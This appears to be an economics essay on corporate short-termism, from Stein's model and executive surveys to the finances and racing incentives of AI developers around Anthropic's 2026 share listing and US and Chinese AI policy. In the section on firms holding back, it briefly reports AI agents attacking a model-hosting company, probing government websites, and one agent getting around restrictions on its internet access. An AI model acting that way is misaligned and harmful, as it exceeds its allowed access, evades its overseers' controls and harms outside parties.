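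Many economists doubt that investors make companies short-sighted. A share is a claim on all of a company's future profits, so cutting a good long-term project should lower the share price, and managers who care about the price should keep the project. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers become short-sighted when they own too little stock or misunderstand how investors value companies.

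### Stein's model

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers who care about the share price can become short-sighted even when investors are fully rational. In his model, a company's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a temporary part, such as the profit on a one-off order. Investors see only the total, so when earnings are higher than expected, they treat some of the surprise as lasting and raise their forecasts for every later year.

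Managers can also raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by spending less on looking after customers. Investors can't see them doing it, because the saving looks the same as a fall in ordinary running costs.

Suppose investors discount at 10% a year and treat 20% of any surprise as lasting. For simplicity, one manager owns all the shares, receives all the earnings as dividends, and plans to sell 5% of the shares this year. The company could spend 100 now on a project that returns 120 next year. That 120 is worth 109 today, so the project is worthwhile.

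If the manager skips the project, this year's earnings are 100 higher. Investors then expect an extra 20 every year, which is worth 200 at a 10% discount rate, so the company's market value rises by 200. The manager gains 100 in dividends and another 10 from selling 5% of the shares at the higher price. Next year the manager, who now owns 95%, loses 114 of the 120 the project would have earned, which is worth 104 today. Skipping the project brings in 110 and costs 104, so the manager skips it.

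The lowest return at which the manager will accept a one-year project is:

required return = [(1 + r) / (1 − f)] × [1 + f × m / r] − 1

Here r is the discount rate, f is the fraction of the shares the manager will sell, and m is the fraction of an earnings surprise that investors treat as lasting. The table gives the required return when r is 10%.

| Fraction of shares the manager will sell | Investors treat 5% of a surprise as lasting | 20% | 50% |
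|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 19% | 27% | 45% |
| 10% | 28% | 47% | 83% |

Managers and investors in this model both discount at 10%, but someone inferring a discount rate from the manager's choices in the example would get 27%. Insecure political leaders can look impatient for a similar reason: like the manager, they expect to give up part of their stake before the payoff arrives.

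So far the investors in the example have taken earnings at face value, but rational investors would expect managers to inflate earnings somewhat and would correct for it. Suppose a company would earn 1,000 a year if its managers left the timing of earnings alone. Instead, they bring forward 100 of earnings every year, which reduces the next year's earnings by 120, so the company reports 980 each year. Investors know roughly what the managers are doing and add 20 back to estimate the underlying earnings. They value the company at 9,800, which is what it is worth when managed this way, although it would be worth 10,000 if the managers stopped.

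But a manager who stopped would report only 880 in the first year, because last year's borrowing would still cost 120, with no new borrowing to offset it. Investors, unaware of the change, would add the usual 20 and estimate underlying earnings of 900. They would treat a fifth of the 100 shortfall as lasting and take 200 off the company's value. Stein compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Managers and investors would both prefer honest earnings, but if investors expected honesty, managers would gain by cheating.

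The fraction f can represent other pressures besides a planned sale. A takeover could force managers to give up their shares at the market price, a company short of cash may have to issue new stock, and pay may depend on the share price. Cash reserves protect managers from this pressure, and firms that must keep raising money, as several AI developers do, are more exposed to it.

The model applies only to investments that outsiders can't easily see. Investors can identify spending on a new factory and allow for it. By the same logic, investor pressure should discourage spending on data centres less than spending on extra testing before a product release, which looks much like any other cost.

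### What executives say and do

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed 20. About 78% of those surveyed said they would give up some economic value to keep earnings smooth. To reach an earnings target, around 80% said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if it meant sacrificing a little value.

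The survey also described a project with a 16% return at a company that paid 12% for its capital. Analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share, and taking the project would lower this year's earnings by 10 cents.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average probability of taking it |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
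| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally good in every row, but executives were much less willing to take it when it would make the company miss the forecast. Executives at technology companies were particularly reluctant. In the second row, their average probability of taking the project was 51%, compared with 61% at other companies.

The last row surprised the researchers, who expected executives to take the project once they had no hope of meeting the forecast. Stein's model can explain the executives' reluctance, because in it investors learn something from every cent of earnings, whether or not the company meets a target.

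Executives gave a similar account in interviews. They said investors expect any well-run company to be able to find a few extra cents to hit its target, and so take a small miss as a sign of hidden problems. One compared this to seeing one cockroach and assuming there are hundreds behind the walls. Others worried about their careers, and one said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job."

Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, and answers to a hypothetical question may not match real decisions. But people rarely volunteer that they damage their own companies, so the true figures could be higher. The executives described the sacrifices as small or moderate, and many thought they were choosing the lesser evil.

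Company accounts show a similar pattern. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) matched analysts' forecasts with the results of about 1,500 American companies between 1990 and 2018. Profits cluster at or just above the forecast, and few fall just below it. Terry compared companies that just met their forecasts with those that just missed.

Research and development (R&D) spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at the companies that just met the forecast, and general running costs grew 3.5 points less. Growth in spending on buildings and equipment did not clearly differ. American accounting rules can explain this contrast, because a company must subtract R&D from profits at once but can spread the cost of equipment over several years. Patent growth over the next four years was also about 23% lower at the companies that just met the forecast.

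The executives' fears seem to have some basis. Top executives who just met the forecast earned 3.6% more than those who just missed it, and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave the following year. The average chance of leaving was 12.3%. Terry warns that none of these comparisons proves cause and effect. For instance, healthier companies may be more common among those that just meet their targets, because they can cut research at the last minute with less harm.

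Companies can also meet a forecast without cutting spending. Shore (2023) examined what happened when mergers between brokerage firms changed the mix of analysts covering a company, and therefore the average forecast. Reported earnings moved one-for-one with the forecasts, mainly through accruals, which are accounting entries that shift income between periods without moving any cash. But executives in the 2005 survey said they preferred to change real spending, and only 8% would alter accounting assumptions. If Shore is right, much of the pressure affects the accounts more than the research budget, although he also found that investors regard these accruals as costly.

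### Shares that are about to vest

A direct test of Stein's model needs a change in how many shares a manager is about to sell. Actual sales are a poor measure, because a chief executive who privately expects bad news might sell shares and cut investment for the same reason. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) instead used the dates when executives' shares and options vest, which is when executives become free to sell the shares or exercise the options. Companies usually set these dates several years in advance, so the dates are unlikely to depend on current business conditions.

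When more equity vested in a quarter, chief executives sold more equity and investment grew more slowly. A fairly large increase in vesting (one standard deviation) went with about $140,000 of extra sales, 16% of the average. Annual growth in R&D and capital spending was also lower, by 0.2% of the company's assets, or 11% of average investment. Companies issued more good news about their earnings in quarters when more equity vested, and chief executives tended to sell soon afterwards.

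Edmans and colleagues considered two other explanations. The first was that boards timed shares to vest when the company had little worth investing in. But the result also held for shares granted at least two years earlier, and few boards could predict a weak quarter that far ahead. The second was that the chief executive had been investing too much, so the cuts were good for the company. Other signs of efficiency should then have improved too, but operating costs did not fall relative to sales.

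This second test is only indirect, since an executive could stop one wasteful project without improving anything else. Edmans (2019) acknowledges in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* that even when pay clearly causes a cut in investment, it is difficult to show that the cut reduces long-term value. The vesting study is therefore strong evidence that managers respond to the current share price, but weaker evidence that this harms their companies.

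### Public and private companies

If stock market pressure makes companies short-sighted, private companies should invest more than public ones. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, by Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, compares public companies in the United States with similar private ones. The data cover about 300,000 company-years between 2001 and 2011, according to Asker and Ljungqvist in *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*.

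Public companies invested substantially less than private ones and responded less to new opportunities. The difference was larger in industries where share prices react most strongly to earnings news. Stein's model predicts this, because managers are more tempted to inflate earnings when investors treat more of an earnings surprise as lasting.

The comparison assumes that a private company with a few owners differs from its public counterpart only in facing less short-term pressure. But the two may also differ in ways the data don't capture. The owners of a private company may enjoy running a larger business even when expansion is unprofitable, and a public company can use its shares to buy other businesses instead of building its own.

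Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, dealt with part of this problem by comparing companies that completed their initial public offering (IPO) with companies that filed for one but withdrew. A company might withdraw because it was weak, so he focused on differences in withdrawal linked to movements in the NASDAQ stock index during the two months after filing. If two similar companies filed in the same year, one might withdraw only because the market fell soon after it filed.

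Andrews (2013), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes a study of nearly 2,000 companies and almost 40,000 patents. It found that going public caused a 40% fall in how often later patents cited a company's new patents, a common measure of their importance. The number of patents did not change. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave companies that went public, and the quality of work by those who stayed fell by 48%.

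The fall in innovation may have causes other than short-termism. Inventors who suddenly become rich have less reason to stay, and new capital lets a company concentrate on selling what it has already invented. But Andrews reports that innovation fell much less where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had more protection from investors, which suggests that pressure on managers played some part.

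Newly public companies also acquired patents by buying other companies. Over five years, these made up almost a third of their total and were better than the patents they produced themselves. In *IPOs and Innovation* (2012), Bernstein cautioned that his results do not show that IPOs harm innovation overall. The study is better evidence about what happens inside a company than about the whole economy, because the prospect of an IPO may encourage people to start innovative companies, and inventors who leave may start more.

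### Where are the losses?

Sceptics start from the point, made in *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, that a trader can gain from an investment without waiting for it to pay off. If investors learn today that a modernised factory will raise profits in ten years, the share price can rise today, and a trader who sells next week still benefits. Rapid trading is therefore not in itself evidence of short-termism. The same paper identifies one way it could do harm, by making prices swing for reasons unrelated to the business and so raising the cost of capital.

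A 1985 study by John McConnell and Chris Muscarella found that share prices outside the oil industry rose when companies announced higher investment. Jensen concluded that managers had no reason to hold investment back. Stein replied that this doesn't follow, because if managers reject every project that returns less than 27%, any project they announce must be very good, and investors should welcome the news all the more.

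Investors also pay high prices for companies that lose money today but may earn a lot later, such as biotechnology start-ups, which is good evidence that they don't simply ignore distant profits. Stein argues that managers of start-ups gain little by inflating current earnings, because those earnings reveal little about a product that doesn't exist yet. A money manager told him that analysts of high-tech start-ups joked, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Established companies face more pressure to inflate earnings because investors learn more from them.

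Stein cites a 1985 survey of about 500 large companies in which American executives ranked a higher share price second among nine objectives, while Japanese executives ranked it last. The researchers who discussed the survey thought this gave successful Japanese companies a real competitive advantage. The economist Steven Kaplan argues that if American companies had been sacrificing their future since then, the losses that critics predicted should have hurt their profits by now, but profits have remained high.

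Two other objections concern national statistics. The law professor Mark Roe notes that American R&D spending has grown over the long run, and that investment also weakened in rich countries where stock markets matter less. Jesse Fried and Charles Wang dispute the claim that large companies starve investment by paying nearly all their profits to shareholders. That claim leaves out the money shareholders put back by buying new shares, and much of that money goes to younger companies.

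These are good reasons to doubt that short-termism has badly damaged the American economy, but a smaller loss could easily escape notice. Terry estimates that short-termism slows growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. After 40 years, output would be about 2% lower than it could have been, a difference nobody could pick out from the economy's other changes over that time.

High profits are also consistent with Terry's estimate, because in his model short-term pressure raises the value of companies by about 1%. Managers enjoy running large research programmes and would spend too much on them if left alone, so boards penalise managers who miss profit targets. This keeps research spending closer to the best level for shareholders, even though some cuts come at bad times.

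Whether short-termism hurts shareholders depends heavily on the model. In an earlier VoxEU column, Terry estimated that short-termism lowered the value of companies by about 1% and slowed growth by about 0.1% a year. Both versions of the model imply slower growth, but only the earlier one implies that shareholders lose.

### Impatience and benefits that go to others

In Terry's later model, shareholders gain from short-term pressure while the public loses, because much of the benefit of research goes to people outside the company. Competitors learn from the research, and customers may get products worth far more to them than the price. A company can therefore do too little for the future either by discounting its own distant profits too heavily or by ignoring distant benefits that go to others.

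Both may operate in cancer research. In *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams compared private research on treatments that need short clinical trials with research on those that need long ones. Trials for late-stage cancer are usually shorter than trials for early-stage cancer or prevention. They found that private investment favoured the shorter projects, and estimated that the value of the years of life at stake was large.

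Even a patient company would behave this way, because patents expire. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing. A company that files just before a three-year trial has 17 years of protected sales, but if the trial takes 15 years, it has only five. Even if it gave all future years equal weight, it would have 71% less protected time to earn back its costs. Patients would still benefit after the patent expired, but the company would earn much less because competitors could sell copies.

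Impatience makes the slow project even less attractive. At a discount factor of 0.95, waiting 12 more years for the same profits cuts their value by 46%. The two causes call for different remedies, with longer patents addressing only the lost patent time and more patient shareholders only the excessive discounting. Budish and colleagues also consider letting trials use earlier signs of success than survival, which would help with both problems by bringing drugs to market sooner.

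An invented example shows how much patience can affect a company's decision to invest. A project costs 100 now and produces benefits worth 400 in ten years. The table gives the present value of the company's share of those benefits, and the company invests only if that value is above 100.

| Share of the benefit the company keeps | No discounting | Discount factor of 0.95 | Discount factor of 0.85 |
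|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 48 | 16 |
| 50% | 200 | 120 | 39 |
| 100% | 400 | 239 | 79 |

A company that keeps at least half of the benefit rejects the project only if it discounts future gains steeply, so a longer time horizon would solve the problem. If it keeps only a fifth, it rejects the project even if it doesn't discount at all, although the total benefit to everyone is four times the cost.

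AI abundance shared with the public resembles the top row. Suppose a year of extra testing would cost a developer $5 billion in lost sales and raise the chance of abundance by 0.1 percentage points. If abundance would be worth $1 trillion to the developer and $100 trillion to everyone else, the testing would be worth $1 billion to a perfectly patient developer and $100 billion to the rest of the world. The developer would skip it because $1 billion is less than the $5 billion cost. If abundance were 20 years away, an annual discount factor of 0.95 would reduce the developer's $1 billion to $0.36 billion, but removing that discounting would not change the decision.

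Managers or owners who care about the public might choose differently, but out of concern for others rather than patience about profits. Patience about profits could even make a developer race harder. Stein thought managers might neglect long-term investments such as charging low prices to win customers who would later find it hard to switch. In AI, the same strategy builds a near-term position, so investors willing to wait decades for profits might fund a faster race.

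## How far ahead can AI firms afford to look?

An AI developer can collect a share of AI abundance only if it is still in business when abundance arrives. Until then, it has to pay for chips, electricity and staff out of sales or new investment. Its cash burn is the rate at which its spending exceeds its revenue, and its runway is how long it can operate before it needs more funding. A developer with a short runway may have to put this year's revenue first, however much its managers care about the distant future.

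Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides the best evidence because it had to publish its accounts before listing its shares. They began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, making Anthropic the first standalone developer of the most advanced AI models to list.

### Anthropic's cash and its bills

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, an article on the prospectus as amended on 2 November. The total, $131.9 billion, was nearly as much as the $141.1 billion in capital it had raised since its founding. On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed its share offering, which raised about $91.6 billion before expenses. A private sale of shares to business partners raised another $26.0 billion. If its other funds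 had not changed since September, Anthropic held about $250 billion after these sales.

Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895.4 billion, almost all of them for computing. Of that total, $69.8 billion falls due within a year of the end of September and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

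Anthropic took on most of its computing commitments very quickly. At the end of 2025 it had $54.6 billion in commitments that it could not cancel, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). It can leave some of the newer contracts early. From 2027, for example, it can end a deal to rent computing power from SpaceX at 90 days' notice (Muppidi and Hirsch, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, 2026). But a $110 billion deal with Amazon lasts until 2036, and Reuters reported in September that Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion whether or not it used the capacity.

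Anthropic's losses make its position look worse than it is. It lost $104.0 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that came from notes and similar instruments that investors could exchange for shares. These rose in value along with the company, and under accounting rules the increase counts as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. The operating loss, which is the loss from the business itself, was $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion.

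Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, puts the company's cash flow in the first half of the year at plus $3.9 billion. Because the company took in more cash than it spent, a runway calculated from those months would be endless and would miss the risk from bills that are not yet due.

### A runway calculation that includes revenue

A more useful estimate compares those bills with the revenue available to pay them. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion. Its accounts for the quarter imply that its cash costs other than computing are about $18 billion a year, excluding non-cash items such as pay in shares. The estimate assumes that Anthropic pays $70 billion for computing in the year from October 2026, and then about $116 billion a year, with the rest of the amount due by the end of 2030 spread evenly.

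If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, its spending would exceed its revenue by $20 billion in the first year and by $66 billion in each year after that. The table shows when its money would run out at three levels of revenue.

| Yearly revenue from October 2026 | Without the money from the listing | With the money from the listing |
|---|---|---|
| $34 billion (half) | July 2028 | September 2029 |
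| $68 billion (unchanged) | June 2029 | After 2030, with about $15 billion left at the end of that year |
| $136 billion (double) | After 2030 | After 2030 |

Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, and two more quarters like that would more than double it, so the company is in no immediate danger. But it has signed contracts that it can pay for out of sales only if revenue roughly doubles and stays at that level, so it needs to keep its customers.

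The calculation omits several things. Anthropic may need more computing than it has ordered, as Mowshowitz expects, or it may cancel some contracts. It could also sell more shares, although investors would probably pay least for them when it most needed the money. Its costs would also change with sales, because it pays fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude. The calculation also leaves out tax, listing expenses, and interest on the company's cash, which exceeded $1 billion in the first half of 2026.

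OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still a private company, and less is publicly known about its finances. Cape Fear Advisors' commentary *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, or $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic lost slightly more per dollar of revenue that year, but only about 4 cents per dollar in the first nine months of 2026.

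OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing from late 2026 until at least 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. If that was the reason, OpenAI gave up early access to a very large source of money for the sake of safety. An AFP article in Hürriyet Daily News also points to a financial advantage, since waiting lets OpenAI see how Wall Street treats its rivals. Either motive could explain the delay, so it is weak evidence of how far ahead OpenAI looks.

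### How long a lead lasts

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, according to the AFP article. That is at least $13.6 billion in three months. Anthropic would have kept some of it without releasing anything new, because many customers would have gone on using the older models. But the company ties its sales to new releases. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes the company as calling a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development".

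AI firms' rivals catch up fast. AFP notes that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has remained the best for long. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download and modify, trail closed ones by about four months on average. One open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Anthropic's flagship, Claude Opus 5.5.

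Prices fall at a similar speed. The investment research firm Morningstar calculates that the same amount of AI work at the same level of performance cost $17 at the end of 2024 and costs 50 cents now. If the decline was steady, the price halved about every four and a half months. A developer that stopped improving its models would soon have to sell them for much less.

Customers still pay extra for the best models. At Vercel, a platform that lets software developers choose among AI models, open models handled more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money customers spent there. A lead is therefore valuable while it lasts, which gives AI firms a strong reason to keep renewing it.

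Many of Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, and five of them provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company has a few months to profit from each lead over its rivals, but it will owe some payments for almost twenty years. According to Hürriyet Daily News, it also warns investors that its precautions may let less cautious rivals improve their models faster.

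The runway figures suggest that Anthropic could easily survive a single voluntary six-month delay, unless the customers who left during it never came back. If the delay reduced its revenue by a quarter for one year, the company would lose $17 billion, or about 7% of the money it held after listing. If it permanently lost half its revenue, it would run out of money in 2029.

### Is it short-sighted to lose billions for a distant prize?

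AI firms like Anthropic do not seem short-sighted. Anthropic's operating loss in 2025 was more than $8 billion on revenue of less than $5 billion, and it has ordered computing power for the 2040s. A company that cared only about this year's results would do neither. Its investors also look well ahead. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that the listing valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer.

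Shortly before it listed, Anthropic accepted a loss to expand its computing capacity, which rules out the simplest kind of short-termism, in which a company sacrifices growth to report a profit. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third, in large part because it bought $5 billion of computing capacity on short contracts. This capacity cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. Managers trying to make earnings look good before a share sale would have bought less of it.

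But investors who care about distant profits may still react strongly to a single quarter, because they use it to forecast later ones. The slowdown that Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* had worried investors. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter and 45% in the third. If sustained for a year, the faster rate would multiply revenue by 36 and the slower one by 4.4. The valuation under discussion fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to around $1.3 trillion, although technology shares were also falling generally.

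Stein's model helps show where the pressure comes from. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders planned to sell about $260 million of stock, or about 1.4% of their stake, and keep more than $18 billion. With the same invented figures as before (a 10% discount rate, and investors who treat a fifth of any earnings surprise as lasting), a manager selling 1.4% of their stake would require a return of 14.7% on a one-year project instead of 10%.

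Anthropic itself sold new shares worth about 7.8% of its total value. If that has the same effect as a manager selling their own shares, the required return rises to 38%. Anthropic's need to raise money therefore gives it a much stronger reason to favour near-term results than its founders' wish to sell their shares does. The 38% depends on an invented figure for how investors react, and Anthropic's investors seem to watch growth more than earnings, but the need to raise money would still be the stronger pressure if that figure were different.

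### Solvency, rank and patience

Firms that must keep their rank to raise the money they need may make near-term choices even if they are patient. In a hypothetical case, a developer will win a prize worth 1,000 in ten years if it survives and no disaster happens first. Delaying its next model for extra testing would cost 10 in sales now and raise the chance of avoiding disaster from 80% to 85%. But the delay would also make the developer less likely to survive, especially if it is short of cash.

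| Developer's choice | Chance of surviving | Chance of avoiding disaster | Chance of winning the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with or without ample cash | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Delay, short of cash | 65% | 85% | 55% |
| Delay, ample cash | 78% | 85% | 66% |

A developer that is short of cash should release now, whatever its discount factor, because a delay would reduce both its sales today and its chance of earning the distant gains. If it were more patient, it would care more about surviving to earn those gains, so it would have more reason to release now.

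A developer's patience affects its decision only if it has enough cash to wait. For the developer with ample cash, a delay raises the chance of winning the prize by 2.3 percentage points, a gain worth 23 in ten years. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, that gain is worth about 14 today, more than the 10 in lost sales, so the developer delays. With a factor of 0.85, it is worth only 4.5, so the developer releases now.

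Falling behind can have the same effect as running out of money. If the rich developer might lose its place at the frontier by delaying, and with it any share of the prize, its chance of still being in contention could fall well below 78%. Below about 75%, a delay makes the prize less likely, and again no amount of patience would justify it.

Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta offer a rough test of whether solvency or rank matters more to AI developers. Both earn large profits from advertising, while Anthropic gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI tools. If developers raced only to stay solvent, Alphabet and Meta should have felt free to slow down. Instead, both are spending heavily on data centres and seeking new capital, so profits from another business have evidently not been enough to keep them out of the race. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI, according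 to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), which also warned in June that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting".

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of rank. Google owns part of Anthropic, rents computing power to it and resells its models, so it can profit from a rival's spending as well as its own. Both companies might also be racing because their managers are impatient or think the danger is small. The comparison shows only that solvency doesn't fully explain why they race.

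Financial pressure is still a large part of the explanation for short time horizons at AI firms without profits from other businesses. Anthropic told investors that it must divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety, and that the returns on its safety work are unclear. It did not disclose how much it spends on that work, but it has said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety.

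### When firms held back

Some analysts believe that no leading developer would slow down if doing so might help a rival. This view gained support in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition suggests that Anthropic was worried about its position relative to competitors, because a company that had simply become less patient would have had no reason to make an exception for when it was well ahead.

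Yet developers did hold back later in the year, without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, after a group of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. It paused training again in September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. On 28 September news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October, for safety reasons. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* in The Indian Express.

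These decisions show that a leading developer will sometimes slow down alone. They are weaker evidence that the firms look far ahead, because the harm they were avoiding was near. A model that attacks other companies can lead to lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation within weeks. Even a manager who cared only about the next year could decide not to release it.

The developers also risked different amounts by pausing. Two weeks is about an eighth of the four months by which open models trail closed ones, so a developer would rarely lose its place by pausing that long. Shelving a finished model is a larger sacrifice, but OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

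Anthropic has responded differently to distant dangers. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, but made the other steps depend on its rivals. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the prospectus, that the whole industry has to slow down or no company will.

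Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, an article from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports Anthropic's explanation that the call to slow down applied to future models that could fully automate AI research, not today's models. Anthropic expects developers to be able to train such models soon and thinks existing safety measures would not be enough for them.

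This answers the charge of inconsistency but raises a harder problem. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If he is right, Amodei wants the industry to slow down at the point where Anthropic's business most depends on going faster. The company could then agree to slow down only if it trusted its rivals to do the same.

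A patient company that feared falling behind would promise to hold back if its rivals did. An impatient company might make the same promise if it expected its rivals to refuse, since it would get credit for restraint without having to hold back. We cannot tell from the essay alone which description fits Anthropic. Anthropic's behaviour once its rivals had accepted a limit would be much better evidence.

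Some critics suspect that AI firms' warnings are marketing. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, was shocked by warnings from Anthropic researchers but thought they might partly be publicity before the listings. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary, points out that Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing on 1 June and published a case for keeping the option to pause AI development on 4 June. The timing is suggestive, but such warnings could also hurt a company about to sell shares. AI shares fell sharply after Amodei called for a slower pace.

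The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are less revealing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, so being frank requires little sacrifice. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates both the danger and how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

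In the days before the listing, Amodei said at an event with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, that Anthropic was "not super fussed" about the month, the day or the market conditions in which it went public. He said the best advice he had received was never to let the company be worth a dollar more than its true value. That is sensible advice for anyone who wants to avoid pressure from investors, because a company with an inflated share price has to keep beating expectations to justify it.

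Such remarks carry no commitment, and it was easy to be relaxed when demand for the shares was so high. Anthropic sold about 956 million shares in the main offering, up from the 801 million it had first marketed, and the underwriters then bought another 147 million. With about $250 billion available, it can now afford a delay of several months. If it still refuses to slow down alone, the reason is much more likely to be fear of losing its rank than of running out of money.

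## Do governments race on AI because they are impatient?

Governments can tax and borrow, so they are much less likely than AI firms to run out of money before AI abundance arrives. It is more likely that their leaders will leave office before then. This explains why governments race only if leaders neglect abundance because they expect it to arrive after they leave. To test this, we need to compare when abundance arrives with when each leader leaves office.

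### Forecasts and terms of office

Forecasters disagree by about two decades on when the payoff will arrive. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, forecasts very capable AI around 2028 to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in June 2026 that its median expert expected AGI in 2050. Part of the gap comes from the institute's definition of AGI, which includes only AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist considered 80% likely.

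Donald Trump is 80, and his term as US president ends in January 2029. China's legislature removed the presidency's two-term limit in 2018, so Xi Jinping, who is 73, can stay in office as long as his party supports him and he is healthy enough.

Abundance would arrive later than capable AI, because factories, robots and power stations take time to build. Drexler's 1,000-fold expansion needs ten doublings of output. The table shows when the tenth doubling would be complete if the first began as soon as capable AI arrived.

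| Capable AI arrives at the start of | Output doubles every three months | Output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Mid-2030 | 2038 |
| 2030 | Mid-2032 | 2040 |
| 2050 | Mid-2052 | 2060 |

Even the earliest date in the table falls after Trump leaves office. He would see some of the gains if AI arrived in 2028 and output doubled every three months, since output would be 16 times as large by January 2029, compared with twice as large if it doubled yearly. Sharing the wealth would take longer, because governments would have to agree on taxes, payments and treaties.

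If AI arrives in 2028, a president could expect to hold a lead in it while in office, though most of the abundance would come under a successor. A short-sighted leader would then have a strong reason to race. If AI arrives in 2050, today's president would see neither the abundance nor the decisive lead, and a short-sighted leader would want only the parts of the race that bring benefits now, such as investment and jobs.

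The weight formula shows how much a term limit matters. In the earlier example, racing brought a larger share of today's economy but cut the chance of abundance by 10 percentage points, so a leader held back only if the later payoff had a weight above 0.26. The next table gives the legacy weight (k) a leader needs to hold back, counting from December 2026 with a yearly discount factor of 0.95. For the leader without a term limit, the 5% yearly chance of losing power is an invented figure.

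| Abundance arrives at the end of | President who leaves in January 2029 | Leader without a term limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 2040 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 2050 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The term limit makes a large difference if abundance arrives in the 2030s and almost none if it arrives in 2050. The last row overstates the second leader's chance of staying in power, because it assumes a constant 5% annual risk of losing it. That implies a 29% chance of still being in power at the end of 2050, when Xi would be 97. On the later forecasts, neither leader can expect to govern in a world of abundance, so both would need to care a great deal about what happens after them to give those gains much weight.

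### What the two governments did

The White House published its AI plan, titled *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Most US cooperation with China on AI risks came in autumn 2026, after AI agents had attacked companies and probed government websites. On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the talks would take place by November.

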